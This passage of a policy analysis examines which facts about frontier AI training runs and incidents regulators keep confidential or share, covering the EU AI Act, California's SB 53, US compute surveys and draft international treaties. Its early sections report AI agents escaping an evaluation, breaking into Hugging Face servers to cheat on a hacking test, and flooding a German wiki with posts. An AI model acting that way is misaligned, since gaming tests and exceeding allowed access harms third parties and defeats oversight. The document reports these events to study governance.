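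Even the filing date might not settle whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident on time. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents produced roughly 18,000 posts over two months, and that outside researchers discovered them. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident may fit neither category, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Outsiders would also need to know which duty OpenAI was reporting under.

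The Commission could fairly withhold the date for a few months so that people don't presume OpenAI guilty before the investigation has finished. That reason is weaker once the case is closed, but an authority that never has to announce the end of an investigation can cite the investigation indefinitely as a reason for secrecy. California's exemption has a similar problem, because it never expires even though the legislature justified it partly by the need to respond to incidents.

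The Hugging Face case suggests that a company can publish a great deal before regulators finish their inquiries. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first post. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. The Commission was still asking questions three months later.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face hack?

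The hack shows how little outsiders can learn about confidential reporting, even when the incident is famous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May and that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

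The agents found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke into the site's systems over the next few days. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability by finding the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published its post the next day.

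Brando Benifei, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 30 July Soares quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, describing Europe's response as "silence".

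A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official gave no dates and does not appear to have been responding to Benifei.

OpenAI's timeline limits what the official can have meant. The hack was public by 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the hack to its own models. If the official meant "public" to refer to OpenAI's post, the Commission had at most about a day's notice of the company's role. Benifei could therefore be wrong about the Commission but right about almost everyone else, including Parliament. OpenAI's July post mentions Hugging Face, the software vendor and outside advisers, but not regulators, so readers could not have learned from it that the Commission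 knew.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The Next Web argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

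Before the officials spoke, the public could not tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly, reported late or decided that it had no duty to report. It also could not tell whether the Commission had asked searching questions or none. Outsiders have even less to go on with a training notification, because a training run that goes well has no victim who could reveal it.

Defenders of confidentiality can answer that courts, auditors and legislators can examine secret files on the public's behalf, as they do for intelligence agencies. This works only if they know that a file exists, and Benifei apparently did not. The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter that warns that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build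 the capacity to verify claims about compute.

Outside experts can add to that capacity. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors analysed the hack in public and raised important questions, such as how hard it was for the models to escape. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked OpenAI for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. These experts could help only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published something about the hack.

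### Publishing the fact of a filing but not its contents

As a compromise, the authority could publish that it had received a filing but keep most of the contents confidential. Few people, if any, seem to have proposed exactly this for training notifications. The AI Act comes closest, because it combines confidential notifications with a public list of models, but it does not require the list to show when a developer filed.

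Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an urgent incident could send officials a simple notice first and a full report later. They want clear confidentiality rules that still let governments inform the public where appropriate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends sharing more information with the public, alongside whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go much further and legally require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked AI agents to do and what the agents did.

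A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 is a precedent. It gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide that it is material. They must describe its nature, scope and timing, but can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The Attorney General can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

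A public register of AI filings could work in a similar way:

| Information | When to publish it | Why not sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and filing date | At launch, or after a year if there is no launch | It could reveal an unannounced model |
| Training compute, as a range | At launch, or after a year if there is no launch | It could reveal the scale of the developer's plans |
| The fact that a developer reported an incident | Within days | An attack might still be under way |
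| What the authority did about it | When it closes the case | It could hinder the investigation |
| Software flaws | Once the vendor has fixed them | Attackers could use them |
| Architecture, training methods and where the weights are stored | Not routinely | They could help rivals or thieves for years |

With such a register, Benifei could have looked up whether and when OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack. The journalist in Lisbon could have compared Run B's notification date with its launch date without making a freedom-of-information request.

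Companies might object that readers would treat every incident report as proof of carelessness, and that this would discourage companies from reporting borderline cases. This is a real risk while definitions are vague. The register could reduce it by including the Commission's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Clearer definitions would help more, because they would leave companies less room to decide that an embarrassing incident did not count.

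A register would also not show whether a filing was accurate. If Run B's developer reported 9 × 10^25 operations, half the true figure, the entry would look normal because it would still be above the EU's threshold. A published range might prompt a former employee or an outside researcher to question the filing, but the AI Office would need to inspect the developer's records to find the correct figure.

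## Can confidential submissions be passed to other governments?

EU law allows a developer's confidential filing to be shared with another government under a confidentiality arrangement, but no known arrangement covers AI filings. California's law lists only American recipients, and the US statute that protects compute reports makes no exception for allies. Most of the sharing that does happen is between national testing institutes, and it depends on companies agreeing to let the institutes test their models.

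### The EU's conditions for sharing abroad

Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states "may" exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, but only "where necessary" and in line with "relevant provisions of international and trade agreements". They must also have concluded bilateral or multilateral arrangements with the country concerned that guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". Because of the word "may", the Commission can refuse a request that meets every condition.

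Article 78's permission to share applies to "confidential information" of any kind, so it covers files on general-purpose models. The permission is one of the limits on the article's "confidentiality obligations", so a developer would have only a weak argument that Articles 53 and 55 apply those obligations without it. That argument would not apply to a training notification, which Article 78 covers directly.

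The requirement that the recipient be a regulator could exclude the bodies most likely to request submissions. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government but has no rules to enforce. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that, unlike the AI Office, the institute does not monitor compliance or investigate possible infringements. An intelligence agency such as the NSA would not normally count as a regulator either.

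Article 78(5) also leaves open who decides whether a country's protection is adequate, and it does not require the Commission to publish an arrangement. Under EU privacy law, which is stricter, the Commission must adopt a public decision before it can treat a foreign country's data protection as adequate, and the Court of Justice has annulled two such decisions about the United States.

Authorities inside the EU have a much firmer right to information. Suppose a German regulator is investigating a high-risk product built on Run B's model (the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples) and cannot finish without information about that model. Under the original Article 75(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the regulator can ask the AI Office for it, and within 30 days the Office must supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

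### Does any arrangement exist?

As of December 2026, there is no known arrangement under Article 78(5) for files on AI models. The EU has agreements with the United States and the UK on protecting classified information, but they would not cover a training notification, which is normally a business secret.

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office and the UK institute as working together on AI safety and security. The two bodies can do much of this without exchanging company secrets, for example by comparing test methods. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested a memorandum between them as a first step towards making test results comparable, and advised keeping proprietary information separate because every extra recipient gives attackers another target. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,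 called in autumn 2026 for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

Other fields show what an arrangement might look like:

- In competition cases, EU and US authorities generally need a company's consent to exchange its confidential information. Companies under investigation on both sides often give it, because it can speed up the case.
- A 2013 agreement lets the EU and Swiss competition authorities exchange some evidence without consent when they are investigating the same or related conduct. It took about 18 months to come into force after signature.
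- Under a 2017 commitment, the US Food and Drug Administration can give EU regulators full reports of its drug factory inspections, including trade secrets.

In each of these cases, both sides have a regulator doing similar work, but the EU has no such counterpart for frontier AI in the US federal government or the UK government.

### California's list of recipients

California law allows the Attorney General and Cal OES to send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They do not have to notify the developer or get its permission.

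SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign government. The law does not expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but a court would probably read the list as excluding anyone not on it. If Cal OES sent an incident report to a federal agency, though, nothing in SB 53 would stop that agency from passing it to an allied government. SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act would not apply to the federal copy, so the agency would need a federal exemption to withhold it from a journalist.

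The list also omits the summaries of internal-use risk. The need-to-know rule for these summaries might allow access for a federal specialist helping Cal OES understand one. But the legislature wrote a transmission rule for only two of the three confidential filings, so Cal OES has no clear authority to send the summaries even to the federal government.

The risks officials must weigh for employee reports do not include exposing the employee, but the Attorney General's annual statistics must protect employees' confidentiality.

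Under SB 53, incident reports might also go to the federal government instead of California. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard, even if that standard does not involve reporting to California. Federal rules would then determine which other governments could see the report.

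### Could BIS show compute reports to an ally?

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which protects the answers to BIS's 2024 survey of AI developers, has no exception for allies. BIS can probably share the answers with other federal agencies, but the argument for such sharing does not extend to foreign governments.

BIS's best way to share a submission with another government would be to make a finding under the statute's exception for national defence. Officials might find it easier to justify disclosure to an ally than to the public, because the Act defines national defence to include military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. If a survey answer revealed that a model could disable British power stations, the Under Secretary could plausibly decide that warning the British government served national defence. A general wish to keep that government informed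 would probably not be enough.

The Trade Secrets Act also requires BIS to have legal authority for a disclosure, and the Under Secretary's finding might supply that authority. The Food and Drug Administration has a clearer basis because its regulations, unlike BIS's survey regulations, set conditions for giving companies' confidential information to foreign regulators.

### Does the 2026 framework restrict sharing with foreign governments?

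On 13 October 2026, Conner asked in Lawfare whether the White House's framework for reviewing models stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the review can check its text, but the administration's conduct provides some evidence.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* says the order told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction later eased, and on 10 September Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access after a delay of about three months.

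Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute and said it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners.

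The administration then reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days.

The reversal makes it unlikely that the framework completely bans sharing models with foreign governments. It might still give the US government access first, or let officials approve foreign recipients one at a time. The framework is officially voluntary, so a developer could in principle ignore it, but export controls are binding, and the June order showed that the administration was willing to use them.

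These events concerned access to models, not to the documents developers submit about them. Telling the UK government that Run B took 1.8 × 10^26 operations would not give it the model. Sharing a detailed account of how the developer trained the model would be more sensitive, because export controls can cover technical information as well as products.

### How the testing institutes exchange findings

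The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both afterwards. The companies had agreed to the tests, so the institutes did not have to share secrets that a company had been legally required to hand over. It is less clear how much one institute may tell the other about a model that only the first has tested.

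The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it depends on developers' goodwill. A company that thought the institute was passing its secrets to other governments could stop cooperating. That gives the institute a strong reason to ask before sharing anything, but it can also lose access quickly, as it did in September.

Sharing the tests themselves is easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. Two governments that each have access to a model can run the same test and compare scores without exchanging the developer's documents.

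The UK has also made newer agreements with Australia and Canada. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes plans to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, and on good testing practice. In October the UK and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. They also plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels can carry classified test results securely, but using them does not give a government permission to pass on a company's secrets.

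### Washington and London ask for Run B's notification

Suppose Run B's American developer notifies the Commission in April, two months before training starts. In May, BIS and the UK institute each ask the Commission for a copy of the notification.

The Commission should refuse both BIS's request for the notification and the UK institute's. BIS enforces export controls, so it probably counts as a regulatory authority, but it has no known confidentiality arrangement with the Commission. The exchange may also be unnecessary, because BIS can send the developer its own mandatory survey while the Defense Production Act remains in force. The UK institute has a stronger case for needing the notification, since it cannot compel the developer to answer, but it is probably not a regulator and has no known confidentiality arrangement with the Commission either.

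Negotiating an arrangement would take too long to help, because Run B's training lasts only about six weeks. Even if the whole process took only as long as the Swiss agreement took to come into force after signature, the UK government would see the notification more than a year after training had finished.

The quickest solution is for the developer to consent to the transfer or to send the UK government a copy itself, which Article 78 does not prevent. The developer might agree to share the compute figure but not the calculation behind it. After the events of September, it might also check with the White House first.

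If thieves stole Run B's weights, the Commission could warn the UK government without revealing anything from the notification. Article 78(4) still allows warnings "in the context of cross-border cooperation", but this probably means cooperation within the EU, since Article 78(5) sets separate rules for countries outside it.

If the Commission eventually shared the notification, each recipient's own secrecy and freedom-of-information laws would apply to its copy. US officials could classify it, because US rules presume that leaking information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security. The UK's Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for confidential information from other states and international organisations, but officials must weigh the public interest before relying on it. Anyone in the world can make a request under the UK law, so the journalist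 in Lisbon could try again there, though she would probably get the same answer as in Brussels.

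## How much would states publish under an international agreement?

The table below shows how four sets of rules would treat the main facts about Run B, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, once the model is on sale. It leaves out anything the developer publishes voluntarily. The 2026 federal framework is secret, so its column relies on the executive order behind it and assumes that the developer submits the model for review.

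| Fact about Run B | EU AI Act | Commerce proposal (never in force) | 2026 federal framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | Public | Authority only | Authority only | Public |
| Developer | Public | Authority only | Authority only | Public |
| Model name | Public | Authority only | Authority only | Public |
| Compute | Authority only | Authority only | Not collected | Not collected |
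| Site | Not routinely collected | Authority only | Not collected | Not collected |
| Purpose | Authority only | Authority only, if BIS asked | Not collected | Public |
| Risk assessment | Authority only, sometimes with a public summary | Authority only | Authority only | Public in summary |
| Incidents | Authority only | Authority only, if BIS asked | Not collected | Authority only |

Eight of the table's 32 cells are marked public, which makes governments look more open than they are. The three in the EU column depend on a list of models that the Commission is not known to have published, and the five in the California column come from a report that the developer writes. The rules would not make any of these facts public before launch. The White House demands that companies disclose incidents, but not as part of the framework.

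### Predicting an international register from domestic rules

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation, so a forecast of what states would publish has to start from the domestic rules. It goes like this:

1. A state will not show its rivals what it withholds from its own citizens.
2. Governments now withhold nearly everything about a large training run except the identity of the model and its developer.
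3. A public international register would therefore contain little more than names.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size but exempts a few, such as medical ones. If the forecast is right, anyone could look up who carried out an exempted run, but not how much compute it used, where it took place or the results of its safety tests.

There is little evidence on how much states would publish under an international agreement. Only three regimes are available to study, one of which never took effect, and the voluntary federal framework adds little because outsiders cannot read it. The EU's and California's rules are still new. None of the rules clearly covers a training run that a government carries out for its own use, and none comes from China.

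### Rivals sometimes learn more than citizens do

States sometimes share information with their rivals that they keep from their own citizens. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. The two sides also shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

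This made sense because Soviet inspectors needed the coordinates of an American missile base to find it and count the missiles there, but American voters did not. Publishing the coordinates would also have revealed them to every other country.

The forecast's first premise can therefore be wrong without the public learning anything more. The US might tell China that Run B took 1.8 × 10^26 operations at a particular data centre, and China might reply with its own figures. Journalists in both countries could still learn nothing. A confidential exchange could even reduce the pressure to publish, because the two governments that most wanted the figures would already have them.

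Arms control has made even a very secretive state publish information about its weapons. During the arms talks of the early 1970s, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of civilians in the Soviet delegation. Yet in 1979 the Soviet Union stated how many strategic missiles and bombers it had, in a document published with the SALT II treaty. The numbers became public even though the treaty never came into force.

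States can publish a missile count more easily than most facts about a training run, because knowing how many missiles a country has does not help anyone build one. A compute figure similarly does not help anyone build a model, although it gives rivals some idea of the model's size. Training code is more like a warhead design, because it would help rivals build a similar model.

### Companies can waive their own secrecy

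Domestic confidentiality mainly protects developers, who remain free to publish their own information, as OpenAI did with its loss data.

An international agreement could make publication much more common. Under the domestic rules, a company hands over information because the law compels it, so it has a good claim to confidentiality in return. A company seeking an exemption from a ban would be asking for a privilege, and governments could make publication a condition. A developer of medical AI might well agree to publish its compute and safeguards if it could not train the model otherwise.

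Medicine has a precedent for this. Drug companies used to treat the existence of some clinical trials as commercially sensitive. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials unless the sponsor had entered them in a public register before enrolling patients. The companies wanted their results in those journals, so they registered their trials, and the public could see each trial's sponsor, purpose and planned size before anyone knew the results.

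A company's consent to publication would not be enough if its government wanted the information kept secret. Few governments now treat compute figures as national security secrets, but more might if the figures came to be used to measure their lead over a rival.

### A treaty can change domestic law

An agreement might lead states to change their existing confidentiality rules. Scher and colleagues give two American examples of treaties that led to new domestic law. Congress passed an act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

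The 1998 act lets the US government give companies' confidential business information to the convention's foreign inspectors, but exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act, so American journalists can't obtain it through a records request. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments report how much of each controlled chemical their countries produce and consume, and the treaty's secretariat publishes national figures for groups of chemicals.

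An AI agreement could follow either model, but the chemical weapons model would be easier to apply. A national total for a group of refrigerants can combine the output of several factories, but if the United States had only one exempted training run in a year, its national total would be that run's compute.

In the EU, a treaty could override the AI Act's confidentiality rules without an amendment to the Act, because international agreements the EU concludes rank above its ordinary legislation. In the United States, a treaty can override state law, including SB 53's exemption from public records requests, although Congress would probably have to pass legislation to give the treaty effect. The EU and the United States would both have to agree to the publication clause, so whether they want one matters more than the legal obstacles.

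### What reciprocity adds

A state that declares its training runs under an international agreement can insist that its rivals declare theirs. This gives it a reason to be open that developers lack under domestic rules, because a developer that notifies the Commission learns nothing about its competitors in return.

Reporting on civilian plutonium shows that public declarations can work. In the late 1990s nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to declare their stocks each year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which publishes the figures. The totals show whether a stockpile is growing without revealing how to make a weapon. China stopped reporting after its 2016 figures, and the other countries could do little about it because the arrangement was voluntary.

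But reciprocity is a better argument for telling a rival than for telling the public. If the United States wants to know about Chinese training runs, it can learn as much from a confidential exchange as from a public register. The countries left out of the exchange would gain most from publication. Japan and Brazil, for example, might have no other way to check whether the United States and China were granting each other generous exemptions.

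How much states publish may therefore depend on the bargaining power of smaller countries. These countries would have a particularly good case for receiving information about incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders, wherever the developer is based. But a government could meet that demand by sending the affected country a confidential report.

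### Why states might be more secretive abroad

Officials who would release a document at home might withhold it if a foreign rival could use it. They would have to assume that their most capable adversary would read every entry in a public register.

The parties would also check one another's declarations with satellites and informants. According to Scher and colleagues, an intelligence agency usually may not pass on another agency's information without permission. Suppose an informant revealed that Run B had used twice the declared compute. If the register's staff corrected the public entry a week later, the developer could work out that someone had informed on it. The country that supplied the tip might therefore insist on leaving the false figure in place.

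Publishing a data centre's location would be more sensitive under an international agreement than under any domestic rule. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop prohibited AI development. A public list of sites could then serve as a list of targets, including for terrorists. But secrecy would do little to protect data centres as large as Run B's, because they are already hard to hide.

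Better technology might eventually make it easier to check a training run while protecting its secrets. If a chip could prove that a developer had stayed below a limit without revealing the developer's code, a government could publish the proof and keep everything else confidential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that such tools, including cryptographic proof that training complied with the rules, are not yet good enough for regulators to rely on. Until they are, inspectors would need to see the code and data, and states would want strict limits on what inspectors could disclose.

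### What already crosses borders

Companies and governments already publish a fair amount about frontier AI for an international audience, which makes the forecast less convincing. But most of what they publish is about finished products or general safety practices.

In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The OECD runs the code's reporting framework. Companies answer a long questionnaire and the OECD posts their answers online. It published the first 20 reports in April 2025, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

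These reports contain much more than names, including how companies identify risks, protect their models and respond to incidents. But the questionnaire covers a company's general practices, not each training run, and it does not require compute figures or the locations of data centres. A company can describe its procedure for handling incidents without mentioning any it has had. No Chinese developer was among the first 20, so the reports are evidence of what companies in friendly countries will tell the public, but provide little evidence of what rivals would disclose to each other.

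China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of them. The first list, in April 2024, had 117 entries, and 302 services had registered by the end of that year. Each entry gives the model's name, the company, the province or city of registration, and the date. The public does not see the company's safety assessment or its description of the training data.

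China therefore publishes a registration date, which the EU's list does not have to include. But inclusion in the Chinese lists depends on offering a service to the public, and there is no compute threshold. A model larger than Run B would not appear if its developer used it only internally or if it were purely military.

The lists are useful to the Chinese government because they help people tell whether a service is legal. A register of exempted training runs could help enforce an international agreement in the same way. If a technician noticed a data centre running an unusually large training job, she could check whether it had an exemption and report it if it did not. For this to work, the register would have to list the exempted sites as well as each model's name and developer.

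On 30 November 2026 UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of major economies will agree during the UK's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails. One is that governments and the public learn about the risks, with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents. Another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks.

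The announcement mentions governments and the public together, whereas the domestic rules nearly always give governments more information. But it does not specify whether both would receive the same information, so a developer could plausibly claim to have met the standard by sending governments a full incident report and the public a paragraph. It also does not mention training notifications or compute. More detail may come soon, because the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

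The UK is also reversing the order assumed in the forecast. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law. If that works, British disclosure rules would follow from the compact, so there would be no earlier British practice on which to base a prediction of the compact.

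Burnham also had a reason to publish that a regulator usually lacks, because a government that wants other countries to act can gain from making its evidence public. On the day of his announcement, he asked the AI Security Institute to release a letter briefing him on the growing risks. Publishing evidence may still not persuade the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs both the United States and China on board.

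### What the draft agreements would make public

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that include detailed verification or enforcement measures. The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the few with a complete treaty text, so readers can check what states would publish under it. MIRI is a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

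The agreement's limits are much lower than any in domestic law. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22, which is a thousandth of the EU's threshold for notification. Run B would be 180 times the 10^24 limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same limits. A new technical body could authorise larger runs for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the United States or China could veto its decisions.

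Suppose a group of hospitals received permission to train a drug-design model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the normal limit. The draft's reporting rules would divide the information as follows:

| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The technical body | All the training code and data and a compute estimate before the run starts, and copies of the model on request |
| The United States and China | Everything the technical body receives or produces |
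| Other parties to the agreement | Possibly a summary of test results, and more if the two governments invite them to take part in a decision |
| The public | Nothing routinely |

Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only permitted techniques. If the hospitals were American, a Chinese inspector would learn a lot about how they trained their model, while the hospitals' patients might not know the run had taken place. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

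The parties would also have to give the technical body a register of their chip clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft does not make this register public or require anyone to publish a list of exempted runs. The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but it could not withhold anything from the United States or China.

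The draft provides for publication mainly when something has gone wrong. A state that attacks or sabotages another's AI project must issue a public statement identifying the activities and assets it targeted, at the time or as soon as security permits. The public might therefore first learn of a training run after an attack on the data centre. The head of the technical body may also release detailed information if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That wording is broad enough to cover many warnings about dangerous models, but it is poorly suited to publishing the compute figure for a harmless medical model.

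Scher and colleagues accept that these powers are in tension with the duty of confidentiality. They reply that the IAEA also has to protect industrial secrets, yet publishes regular and detailed reports. Its reports on Iran, for example, have given the quantity of uranium enriched to each level. This is a good precedent for publishing numbers when a country's compliance is in doubt, but a weaker one for routine openness. The IAEA also answers to a board of 35 countries, while the technical body in the draft would answer to two, at least at first. Either country could probably block a publication that embarrassed it.

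The draft also sketches steps that countries could take before a full agreement, with more specific information going to a smaller audience. The United States and China would start with limited public disclosures about emerging risks. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as data centre locations. They would also warn each other before very large training runs.

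Another version of the treaty, *Article IV*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. Its international agency would share information about a declared run only if it found a violation, and would then inform all the parties. Compared with the MIRI draft, this would tell Washington and Beijing less about each other's lawful runs, but smaller countries would learn more about unlawful ones. The two drafts are otherwise very similar, so they should not count as independent evidence of what negotiators would choose.

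The low thresholds could allow the technical body to publish totals by country or purpose without exposing any one developer. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so far more organisations would have to report than under the domestic rules. Exempted runs would be much rarer, so the body probably could not do the same for them.
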